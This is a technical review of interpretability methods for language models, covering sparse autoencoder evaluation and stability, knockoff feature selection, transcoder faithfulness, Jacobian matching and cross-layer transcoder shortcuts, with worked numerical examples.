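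The probing result is the hardest for defenders of SAEs to dismiss. Almost any concept will correlate with some of an SAE's tens of thousands of latents, so finding one latent that predicts a concept well is weak evidence that training found the concept. The fully trained SAEs were still significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons across layers and models. Each SAE had only three training runs, so the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons doesn't show that the scores are equal.

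The restricted versions of TopK SAEs also scored close to the fully trained one on Gemma. Korznikov and colleagues take this to mean that TopK's success on artificial data does not transfer to real activations. But their main argument is that these scores can't be used to tell whether an SAE has found the true features. If that is right, the scores can't show that TopK failed to find them either. They describe the study as a criticism of current evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs, and the results support that narrower reading.

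### Random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the SAE and reported that automated interpretability scores did not distinguish randomised models from trained ones.

A readable latent in an untrained model can be accurate, because a transformer's activations contain each token's embedding even when its weights are random. A latent for the word "freezer" could therefore correctly describe the activations of a network that has learned nothing about freezers. In a trained network, the same latent might reflect something the network computed or only which word is present. A high interpretability score doesn't distinguish these cases, so a researcher who wants to claim that the network has learned a concept should check that the latent doesn't also appear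 in an untrained copy.

### Training the same dictionary again

If SAEs found the units a network uses, retraining one should produce much the same latents. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) report in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that Paulo and Belrose's SAEs learned substantially different features.

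Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. To compare two dictionaries, they paired every latent in one with a single latent in the other so that the total similarity was as high as possible. They did this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

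| SAE | Activations | Both pairings agree | Both similarities also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Agreement between the two pairings is weak evidence that the latents have the same meaning. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the first latent responded to medical topics and the second to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

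These differences did not show up in the usual scores. With 25 million activations, reconstruction was already very close to the reference, and probing with a single latent was close even with 5 million. Interpretability scores sometimes got worse with more data. Two SAEs can therefore score alike while sharing few latents, which is a problem for anyone who treats a high score as support for particular latents.

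It is less certain how much of the improvement comes from additional data. Ghosh and colleagues report that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each activation only once. These two statements conflict, because with batches of 2,048, 5 million activations last for only about 2,400 steps, while 500 million last for about 244,000. If the runs with less data took fewer steps, some of their latents may still have been changing when training ended.

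The runs also seem to have started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights had been independent. A shared start makes agreement more likely, so the percentages could be lower with a new seed. It would also help to know how well two runs on 500 million activations agree, because that is the highest agreement one could expect from a smaller run.

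### Different latents in the same subspace

Unstable latents aren't necessarily noise. Ghosh and colleagues cite Lan and colleagues, who found that the spaces spanned by SAE features remain similar even across language models. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that the latents that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, but cluster in low-dimensional subspaces that recur across seeds.

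Take a four-dimensional subspace. One SAE might have latents along its four axes, and another along these directions:

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½)

The two sets span the same space, but no direction in one has a similarity above 0.5 with any direction in the other, so the match would be 0% at a threshold of 0.7. If the activations are spread evenly in all directions within the subspace, neither set describes them more sparsely, and the random initialization determines which one the SAE learns.

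Both dictionaries then describe the activations equally well, but one may describe the network better. If a later layer reads along the first axis, only the first dictionary has a latent for the variable it reads. Training more SAEs would show that the choice of axes is arbitrary, but not which axes the network uses. A researcher could treat the whole subspace as the unit, as with the groups of latents that trace out a circle, or look at what the later layer reads.

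Stability doesn't prove that a latent is right either. In the earlier absorption example, training favours a latent for initial S that stays inactive on "short" because it lowers the loss, so every run could learn the same faulty latent. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the dataset grows, SAEs trained on a fixed fraction of it converge on the same latents. But their proof assumes that all the best solutions share one set of latents, and it doesn't show that this set matches the variables the network uses.

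### Controlling false discoveries

A researcher who searches thousands of latents for one that tracks sentiment will find some that do so by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this problem with a statistical method called knockoffs, which creates an artificial copy of each latent. The copy has the same correlations with the other latents as the original, but is generated without using the sentiment labels. Any apparent link between a copy and sentiment, beyond what the real latents explain, is therefore due to chance.

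Enkhbayar trained a classifier on the real latents and their copies together, and gave each latent a score:

W = |weight of the real latent| − |weight of its copy|

For a latent with no link to sentiment, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with W below −t therefore estimates how many unrelated latents have W above t. The method adds one to this number, divides by the number of latents with W of at least t, and picks the smallest t for which the result is no more than the chosen error rate.

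Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M, a small language model, on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. With the error rate limited to 10%, the method selected 129 latents with W of at least 0.158. At most 11 latents could have had W at or below −0.158, since (1 + 11)/129 is 9.3% and a twelfth would raise the rate above 10%.

The 10% guarantee depends on how well the copies imitate the originals. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution, which fits SAE latents poorly because many are exactly zero on most inputs and none can be negative. Enkhbayar acknowledges that this is an approximation.

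Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the latents represent noise or spurious correlations, but this doesn't follow. A latent for legal language wouldn't be expected to predict the sentiment of a film review. The method also measures what a latent adds to all the others, so if two latents share the same information, it may select neither.

For the 129 selected latents, the test checks for correlation with a label that people assigned to the text, not whether Pythia uses the latents. Given Korznikov and colleagues' probing results, some latents from an SAE with a frozen decoder would probably pass too. Knockoffs are a sound way to shorten a long list of candidates before testing them with interventions.

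### Finding concepts without claiming units

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) defend SAEs on grounds that don't require the latents to be the network's own units. They argue that SAEs may be a poor choice for acting on a concept a researcher has already specified, but are especially good at suggesting concepts nobody had thought of.

This distinction fits much of the evidence. On 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers using SAE latents did no better than those using the original activations. Peng and colleagues point out that an SAE's reconstruction can only lose information about a concept. Wu and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning were better than SAEs at making a model mention a given concept. Such results led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give SAE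 research a lower priority in 2025.

Other tasks require finding a concept that isn't specified in advance. To find out what makes news headlines popular, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on vector representations of the headlines, selected the latents that best predicted readers' engagement, and had a language model describe them. This produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, including topic models and direct prompting, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. Other researchers used SAEs to find differences between versions of a model. They found, for example, that one version of the open model OLMo 2 was better than a smaller one at using archaic spellings in historical texts.

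Once an SAE has suggested a concept, the researcher can label the texts for it directly and test the hypothesis without using the latent again. It then matters little if the latent misses some cases or would not appear in another training run. A second run might even be useful, because it could suggest different concepts.

Peng and colleagues also count explanations of a model's own behaviour as discovery, including the work on how Claude adds 36 and 59. Here the researcher can't discard the latent in the same way. Labelling texts can confirm that readers prefer headlines about protests, but the claim that a network adds numbers by combining an approximate sum with a final digit is about the network's internal steps. Confirming it requires evidence that the network sets these values and that later layers use them.

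## Whether transcoders copy the mechanism they replace

An SAE describes what an activation contains, while a transcoder replaces an MLP block's calculation. If the transcoder computes the block's output in the same way as the block, a researcher can learn the block's method from the transcoder's latents. Otherwise, an explanation based on those latents is right about the transcoder but wrong about the network.

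### Connections that hold for every text

Suppose an SAE before an MLP block has a latent for Polish surnames, and patching it in one text shows that it helps to activate a latent after the block. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish how the two latents are related in general. English surnames might activate the later latent too, and in other texts the Polish surname latent might be active while the later one is not. The effect can vary between texts because it passes through the block's neurons, and a neuron's response depends on everything else in its input. If the surname latent adds 2 to a ReLU neuron whose other inputs total 1, the neuron's output rises from 1 to 3. If the other inputs total −5, it stays at 0.

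Direct connections between transcoder latents at the same token don't have this problem, because they come from fixed weights. To test how informative they are, Dunefsky and colleagues picked latents in GPT-2 small at random and tried to infer what they respond to without seeing any of the input texts. One latent in layer 8 had strong connections from latents for semicolons at the same token, and from latents for surnames, years and an opening bracket at earlier tokens. The researchers guessed that it responds to semicolons inside citations. When they looked at the texts that activate it most, they found such semicolons, as in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

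This is good evidence that the connections explain the latent, but weaker evidence about the MLP blocks, because the encoder and decoder directions belong to the transcoders.

Dunefsky and colleagues also studied a task with a partly known circuit. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small has to predict a two-digit year above 37. Hanna and colleagues had shown in 2023 that the layer 10 MLP is important for this task, and had examined its neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues ran 100 prompts, one for each starting year from 1700 to 1799, and ranked the layer's neurons and the transcoder's latents by how much their activity varied across the prompts. They kept only the top few units and set the others to zero.

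With fewer than 24 units, the latents preserved more of the model's preference for later years than the neurons did. Adding the 24th latent sharply reduced performance because it promoted all two-digit years about equally. Leaving that latent out removed the drop. The latents that varied most responded to starting years within a certain range and promoted the years that follow. The full transcoder did not recover all of the original performance.

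The latents therefore give a shorter description of the layer's behaviour. Dunefsky and colleagues say only that the computation may approximately happen this way. Their caution is right, since a description could be shorter because it uses the network's real units or because it substitutes a simpler method that gives similar answers.

### Readability and accuracy compared with SAEs

Dunefsky and colleagues mixed 50 random latents from a transcoder for an MLP in Pythia-410M with 50 from an SAE trained on the same MLP's input, and judged each latent without knowing which it came from. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents, a difference too small to mean much. But 16 of those 38 SAE latents seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the 41 transcoder latents.

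They also compared how much the language model's prediction loss rose when the dictionary's output replaced the MLP's. At the same sparsity, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better in all three models. They tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used the same rate for the SAEs, so the comparison may have favoured transcoders.

Paulo and colleagues repeated the comparison with TopK dictionaries and automated scoring. A language model described each latent, then used the description to predict which of 100 texts activated it. Half of the texts did. The table shows the language model's accuracy and the increase in the original model's prediction loss, both in per cent. Dashes mark combinations without a result.

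| Model and number of active latents | Accuracy, SAE | Accuracy, transcoder | Accuracy, skip transcoder | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, transcoder | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32 | 70.2 | 78.7 | 80.9 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M, 64 | 67.2 | 77.5 | 81.1 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M, 32 | 72.7 | – | 83.8 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 32 | 71.7 | – | 79.4 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
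| Gemma 2 2B, 32 | 75.8 | – | 79.6 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

Both kinds of transcoder were more readable than the SAEs. But on Pythia-160M the plain transcoders raised the loss more than the SAEs did, unlike in the earlier study. Their loss also increased when more latents could be active, which should have made the task easier, so training may not have gone well.

Paulo and colleagues explain why an MLP is hard to imitate with few latents. For small changes to its input, an MLP behaves like a matrix that can have a high rank, meaning it passes on changes in many independent directions. A plain transcoder with 32 active latents can pass on changes in at most 32 directions, while the residual stream of Pythia-160M has 768. The skip connection's dense matrix supplies the missing directions.

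The dense matrix improves accuracy by moving part of the calculation out of the latents. Paulo and colleagues left analyzing this matrix to later work and did not trace circuits with their transcoders. They also found that transcoders absorb general latents into specific ones about as much as SAEs do. Transcoders are easier to read than SAEs, but neither readability nor loss shows whether they work like the MLP.

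### How often a replacement model agrees

Replacing a single MLP is easier than replacing all of them, because errors in early layers change the input to later ones. Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in a model, and the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the prompts in a set that excluded the easiest cases. Agreement improved with dictionary size and was higher for cross-layer transcoders than for ordinary ones.

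Other reported figures come from different kinds of prompt, so they can't be ranked against this one. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small with an L0 of 79 reached a token accuracy of 59%. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on prompts from the tasks it studied. The paper uses this result to rule out a poor decomposition as the reason one circuit did not appear in the small model. Matching outputs don't fully rule that out, because a transcoder can produce the right token while skipping a step that the network takes.

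### Testing the connections by intervention

Ameisen and colleagues tested their attribution graphs by changing latents and comparing the effects with the graphs' predictions. For "36+59=", they suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6. This suppressed the later latents for the final digit but left those for the approximate size mostly intact, and the model answered 98. That answer ends in 8, like 9 + 9, as if the model had added the remaining digit to itself. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 didn't fit this pattern, because the model answered 91 and 6 + 6 ends in 2. The graph had identified two separate paths, but it didn't predict the exact answers.

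Some of the predicted effects are almost guaranteed. Suppose that in the graph, latent A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes the answer. In these experiments, the researchers added A's changed contribution while holding the attention patterns fixed, so the direct effect on B follows from A's decoder and B's encoder, whatever the network does. Ameisen and colleagues say they get this effect "for free" and that the real test is whether C and the answer also change.

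In a broader test, they ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how later latents changed. The rank correlation between the influence shown in the graphs and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order. The graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which latents affect which others.

Ameisen and colleagues also made the same small changes in the original model and in the local replacement model, which adds the errors back in and holds attention fixed. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. This mismatch is considerable after only one layer. For two changes of equal length, a similarity of 0.8 means that the squared length of their difference is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 times that of either change. The mismatch grew over later layers, especially in the size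 of the changes, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse. They suspect that the sizes differ so much because the replacement model keeps the normalisation factors fixed.

Their case studies are easier tests than this one. They usually changed groups of latents, often by setting them to negative multiples of their original values, and reported results from the layer where intervening had the largest effect. Tests like these can confirm the broad outline of a circuit without confirming each connection in it.

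### A transcoder that memorises

Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that when researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders, they underestimated the importance of mechanistic faithfulness (reaching the right output by the same steps as the model). An SAE with readable latents still describes what the activations contain, even if it can be awkward for studying a calculation. But a transcoder can have readable latents and low error and still describe a calculation the model doesn't perform.

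An ordinary transcoder can diverge only so far from the mechanism it replaces, because it has to reproduce each MLP's output in a single nonlinear step. Olah compares this with sorting algorithms. Two algorithms can produce the same sorted list by different methods, but if their memory also had to match after every step, they would probably be the same algorithm.

To show that one step is still enough for a difference, he uses a layer that computes absolute values:

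y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

For x_i = 0.8 the two terms are 0.8 and 0, and for x_i = −0.8 they are 0 and 0.8. Each coordinate is independent of the others. In the training data most coordinates can be zero, and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns two latents per coordinate that almost exactly match the two terms in the formula.

Olah then made one point appear repeatedly:

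p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

The faithful transcoder activates three latents on p, one for each nonzero coordinate. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder also learned a latent of the form

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

One latent responds to p as a whole and writes p as its output. With λ = 10 and b = 29, for example, its value on p is 10 × 3 − 29 = 1, and it stays at 0 unless the first three coordinates add up to more than 2.9. The latents for the individual coordinates changed direction so that they no longer activated on p, which leaves one active latent instead of three.

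The original layer has no special response to p, so the transcoder has memorised something that the layer did not. This lowers the training loss, which penalises active latents. If p makes up a share r of the data and each active latent adds c to the penalty, replacing three latents with one for p lowers the average penalty per input by 2rc. This fits Olah's finding that memorisation depends on the product of how often the point repeats and how strongly training favours sparsity.

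Using fewer active latents on p can cause errors on other inputs. A latent for x₁ can stay inactive on p if it reads, for instance, x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃. It still gives 0.8 for (0.8, 0, 0), but it gives 0.56 instead of 0.8 for (0.8, 0.4, 0). If the latents for x₂ and x₃ change in the same way, all three are inactive at (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), and so is the latent for p. The transcoder then returns zeros, while the original layer returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Random data would rarely include a point like this, so the average error could still be low.

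Real training text also contains repeated passages. A latent for one of these passages would be faithful if the language model had memorised the passage and unfaithful if the model had used general rules to predict it, but the latent would look the same in both cases.

### Matching the Jacobian

Olah's proposed remedy is to compare how the two systems respond to small changes. The Jacobian is the matrix that records how much each output changes for a small change in each input. At p, the absolute-value layer and the memorising transcoder from the example have these Jacobians for the first three coordinates:

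| | Change in x₁ | Change in x₂ | Change in x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, y₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Original, y₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Original, y₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Transcoder, y₁ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Transcoder, y₂ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Transcoder, y₃ | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Both give (1, 1, 1) at p itself. If x₁ rises by 0.01, the original raises y₁ by 0.01 and leaves the other two alone, while the transcoder raises all three by 0.1. Jacobian matching adds a penalty for this difference to the training loss:

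‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²_F

The notation means the sum of squared differences between entries. Here the sum is 3 × 9² + 6 × 10² = 843, compared with 0 for the faithful transcoder.

The Jacobian is informative because it depends on the weights but stays the same under weight changes that don't affect the layer's behaviour. Examples are swapping two neurons, or doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights while halving its output weights. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is the sum of the products of each active neuron's output and input weights, so across many inputs it also reflects which neurons are active together.

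For an MLP with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the Jacobian has almost 590,000 entries, too many to calculate for every token. Olah avoids this by comparing the effect of a random change v:

‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

If the entries of v are independently 1 or −1, the average of this quantity over many random changes equals the full sum. Each v needs only one ordinary gradient calculation. In the absolute-value problem, the added penalty removed the latent for p, but the latents for the first three coordinates remained slightly rotated.

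A transcoder can do well on this objective without copying the mechanism, because latents that are barely active can correct its Jacobian. For example, the latent ReLU(100x₁ − 99.99) has a value of only 0.01 at x₁ = 1, so it adds little to a penalty on the sum of the values, but its slope with respect to x₁ is 100. Olah found that this is less of a problem with a tanh penalty, which rises steeply at small values and then levels off, so it comes closer to counting active latents. He suggests that penalising each latent's contribution to the Jacobian might also help.

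Matching the Jacobian exactly may also be undesirable if the network uses superposition. Suppose one active feature is spread over ten neurons that also help to represent other features. The Jacobian then has one strong direction of influence for the active feature and nine weak ones for the other features, which are side effects of sharing neurons. A transcoder that reproduced the weak directions would need extra latents for interference that the network would work better without. Olah therefore recommends moving closer to the true Jacobian without expecting to match it. He presents the note as preliminary, and its results come only from the toy problem.

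### Skipped steps in cross-layer transcoders

The comparison with sorting algorithms depends on matching the network at every step. A cross-layer transcoder loosens this requirement, because a latent in an early layer can write directly to the MLP outputs of later layers. The transcoder still has to reproduce each layer's output, but it doesn't have to calculate that output from the layer's input.

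This freedom shortens the paths through the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues report that the average path from input to output has 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. When the model had to name the country that goes with Copenhagen, as Croatia goes with Zagreb, the ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven latents that all stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with latents in layer 1.

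If the later layers only strengthen the same feature, nothing important is lost. But in the ordinary transcoders, Copenhagen latents also activated a Denmark latent, and the two groups then reinforced each other. This interaction does not appear in the cross-layer graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if it also happens in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the problem on a small network with known steps. The network calculates (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR means that exactly one of the two is 1. The researchers set the weights by hand. The first layer has four neurons:

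e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a = 1 and b = −1, then e = 1 and f = 0. If a and b are equal, both are 0. The second layer has one neuron that combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

When both XORs are true, the sum is 2 and i = 1. When only one is true, the sum is 1 and i = 0.

A cross-layer transcoder with 32 latents per layer, trained on all 16 possible inputs, reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly, but only eight latents ever became active, all in the first layer. Four of them each detected one of the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the answer. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding values.

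Together the eight latents form a lookup table from inputs to answers. The transcoder never calculates i from e, f, g and h, although the network does. Ordinary transcoders trained separately for each layer kept this step. The second layer's transcoder receives only that layer's input, and it learned to read the four intermediate values and activate only when the answer is true.

### Why extra decoders are nearly free

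The sparsity penalty makes such shortcuts attractive. With TopK, only the number of active latents counts, so a latent that is already active can write to any number of later layers at no cost. Ameisen and colleagues' penalty does take account of decoders. For each latent it is proportional to

tanh(c ‖W_dec‖ a)

where a is the latent's value, c is a constant, and ‖W_dec‖ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one. If a latent writes a vector of length 1 to one layer, ‖W_dec‖ is 1. If it writes to two layers, it is √2, or about 1.41, and for nine layers it is only 3.

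Suppose that ca = 1. The sparsity penalty is tanh(1) = 0.76 for a latent that writes to one layer and tanh(1.41) = 0.89 for one that writes to two. Writing to the second layer adds 0.13 to the penalty, while activating a separate latent there would add 0.76. Training therefore favours the early latent whenever it can predict what the later layer will write.

Replacing several steps with one usually takes many more latents, because a lookup table needs an entry for each combination. The Boolean network has only 16 possible inputs, so the table fits easily. A language model can receive far too many different texts for a complete table, so its transcoder may have to learn more of the intermediate steps. It is most likely to skip those steps for common phrases.

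### Signs of skipping in language models

If cross-layer transcoders are biased toward early latents, their activity should be concentrated in the first layers. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder and ordinary transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 latents per layer. L0 in layer 0 of the cross-layer transcoder was often more than three times that of later layers, while L0 in the ordinary transcoders was similar across layers.

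They also built attribution graphs for dozens of prompts in Gemma 2 2B. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the positive influence on the predicted token came from latents in layers 0 and 1. With ordinary transcoders, the cumulative positive influence grew roughly in proportion to depth. Different groups trained the two sets of transcoders, so training could explain some of the difference.

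Neither result distinguishes harmful skipping from the intended benefit, because a cross-layer latent that correctly replaces a chain of seven Copenhagen latents also moves activity and influence to an early layer. To show that the transcoder has skipped a step, a researcher must find an intermediate variable that the network uses and the transcoder lacks.

The researchers' best candidate comes from the MIT licence, a standard software licence. Gemma continues its words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". In ordinary transcoders, two groups of latents appear to combine to produce this word. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. The second group activated on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering against this group changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling"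 and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the second group. It had a latent that promotes forms of "sell" and another that responds to the commas in this list, but these connected mostly to latents in layers 0 and 1. One graph suggests that the model applies general grammar and adds a correction for the memorised word, and the other that it only recalls the passage.

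The new prompts and the steering show that Gemma contains a variable for lists of verbs and that changing it affects the output. They don't show how much Gemma relies on that variable when completing the real licence. If Gemma does recall the passage directly, the cross-layer graph is right and the other graph includes an extra step. A better test would stop the later layers from reading what the earlier ones wrote. Gemma should still make the same prediction if the layers merely repeat the same feature, but not if a later layer transforms an intermediate result.

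Goodfire's transcoder for GPT-2 small also shows hints of lookup tables. In Hanna and colleagues' analysis of the year task, neurons promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones, adjusting as the starting year changes. Some of Goodfire's latents are much narrower. One contributes only when the starting year ends in a number from 6 to 14, and another only when it ends in 11. A third mostly promotes years above 60, whatever the starting year is.

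Goodfire notes that the narrowest latents look like special cases. But it chose them from the graph for a single prompt, in which the war began in 1711, and selecting across many prompts might have produced a cleaner set. The latent that contributes only for 11 also activates before many small numbers in ordinary text, so it may be less specialized than it looks on these prompts. Another latent promotes even years after odd ones, and in other texts it responds before the second half of contrasting pairs such as "pros and cons", which suggests a more general mechanism than a lookup table.

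### When a skipped step matters

Someone who only wants to predict a model's behaviour may not mind if the transcoder uses a different mechanism. The Boolean function doesn't need two layers, and the cross-layer transcoder gives the right answer for all 16 inputs. On this view, unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The small network was built for Boolean inputs, and those 16 are all of them, so a test would need fractional values such as a = 0.5.

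Wrong predictions about interventions are easier to demonstrate. With a = c = 1 and b = d = −1, both e and g are 1, so the answer is 1. If a researcher sets e to 0 before the second layer reads it, the sum falls to 1 and the network's answer falls to 0. In the cross-layer transcoder, the answer stays at 1 because the first-layer latents have already written it and no second-layer latent reads e. Anyone who used this graph to choose which values to change would pick the wrong ones.

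A transcoder can also predict a layer's outputs correctly without following the steps the layer uses. Two programs can agree on every multiplication even if one uses repeated addition and the other uses the method taught in school. The difference matters to a researcher who wants to know whether a model works out an intermediate result or recalls the answer. The researcher can't find this out with a tool that turns calculations into recall.

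The Boolean network shows that a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step and that its training objective rewards doing so. It is still unclear how often this happens in language models, because the evidence is indirect and there are few detailed comparisons. Attribution graphs from cross-layer transcoders are therefore more reliable as evidence that a network uses a variable than as evidence that it doesn't.

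### Changing the penalty or the connections

The simplest proposed remedy is to measure the length of each of a latent's decoder vectors and add up the results. A latent that writes vectors of length 1 to nine layers would then have a total length of 9 instead of 3. In an informal attempt with Qwen 3, this made little difference to how activity was spread over the layers. It also produced a wider range of decoder lengths, which made the tanh penalty harder to tune.

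Another proposal is to limit how far ahead a latent can write. In an 80-layer model, a latent that can write only to the next five layers can't replace a calculation that spans twenty layers. Training would also need far fewer decoders. But a latent could still skip steps within its five layers, and a feature that persists through the whole model would need several latents again.

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) leaves the MLP in place and trains two TopK SAEs together, one on the MLP's input and one on its output. The SAEs are trained to reconstruct the activations and to make the Jacobian between their latents sparse, so that each input latent affects few output latents and each output latent depends on few input latents. If 32 latents are active on each side, at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries of the Jacobian can be nonzero on a given token, which makes it practical to compute.

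This method still uses the original MLP to compute the layer's output, so it can't substitute another function, but it can still favour the wrong latents. In Olah's example of the repeated point p, a latent for (1, 1, 1) before the layer and another after it would have one connection, while separate latents for the three coordinates would have three. Optimising only for sparse connections would therefore still favour treating p as a special case. Olah's penalty favours a Jacobian that matches the original MLP's, whereas this method favours the sparsest one.

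*sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* applies a related idea to cross-layer transcoders. Many of the resulting latents and connections are interpretable, but the paper also reports cases where the dictionaries split a feature and missed the direction that matters for the computation. Chughtai and Bushnaq predicted this weakness for methods that favour sparse activations, and sparse connections did not remove it.

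### Units that apply a transformation

Part of the mismatch may come from the form of the latent. A transcoder latent adds up its inputs, applies a threshold and writes in one fixed direction. Ameisen and colleagues show that a latent of this form can't respond only to one particular sum, such as 5, in a single step. Suppose it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Each number adds a fixed amount to the latent's input, so the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs are both above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the latent also responds to a sum of 4 or 6. This is why their graphs for addition need an intermediate layer of latents for particular combinations of digits.

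A gated neuron, which multiplies two readings of its input, doesn't have this limit. For a sum s, it could calculate

(6 − s) · ReLU(s − 4)

This is 0 when s = 4, 1 when s = 5 and 0 when s = 6. So even with perfect training, an ordinary transcoder for a gated MLP, such as Llama's, has to break some single steps into several.

*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) replaces latents with larger units. Its Mixture of Decoders expands an MLP into tens of thousands of small layers, each with its own linear transformation, and uses only a few of them on each input. An active unit's output therefore depends on the input as well as on how strongly the unit is active. A unit could compute the product above if it were gated by ReLU(s − 4) and its linear transformation produced 6 − s.

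*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* proves that each of these transformations can have full rank, so the method avoids the limit of one direction per active latent that Paulo and colleagues identified. The paper reports a better balance of sparsity and accuracy than plain or skip transcoders, with competitive interpretability. Anthropic developed a closely related method at the same time. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues describe it as unfinished in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*.

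A unit that applies a whole matrix is harder to interpret than a transcoder latent. The latent writes in a single direction, so a researcher can label it and calculate its connection to a later latent with one dot product. The matrix unit can write in many directions, so a researcher who knows when it is active must still explain how it transforms its input.

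## Neurons and weight components as alternative units

A transcoder can omit a step of the network's computation or add one, because researchers train it separately from the network it imitates. Neurons avoid this risk because the network itself computes with them. Researchers have mostly avoided using neurons because they are polysemantic, but this may have been premature. Arora and colleagues traced circuits of neurons that are about as small as circuits of SAE latents, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder latents closely copy single neurons. Other researchers decompose the network's weights instead of its activations.

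### Why neurons are a natural choice

Most of the vector spaces in a transformer have no preferred axes. Leaving normalisation aside, if you rotated the residual stream and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the outputs would not change. A single coordinate of the stream, or of an MLP block's output, therefore has no special role.

The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so the network's calculation depends on which axes it uses. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis. For example, suppose two neurons receive the inputs (1, −1). A ReLU turns these into (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with single neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that they do.

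### Small circuits of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tests neurons on subject-verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Arora and colleagues used four sentence templates, some with a distracting second noun. For each template, they scored the model's units on 300 sentence pairs and tested the resulting circuits on another 40.

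To test a circuit, they kept its units and set all other units of the same kind to their average values. They then measured m, the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with everything − m with nothing)

If m is 4 for the full model, 0 when every unit is at its average, and 3.8 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the reverse, setting only the circuit's units to their averages. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the same formula should give 0.

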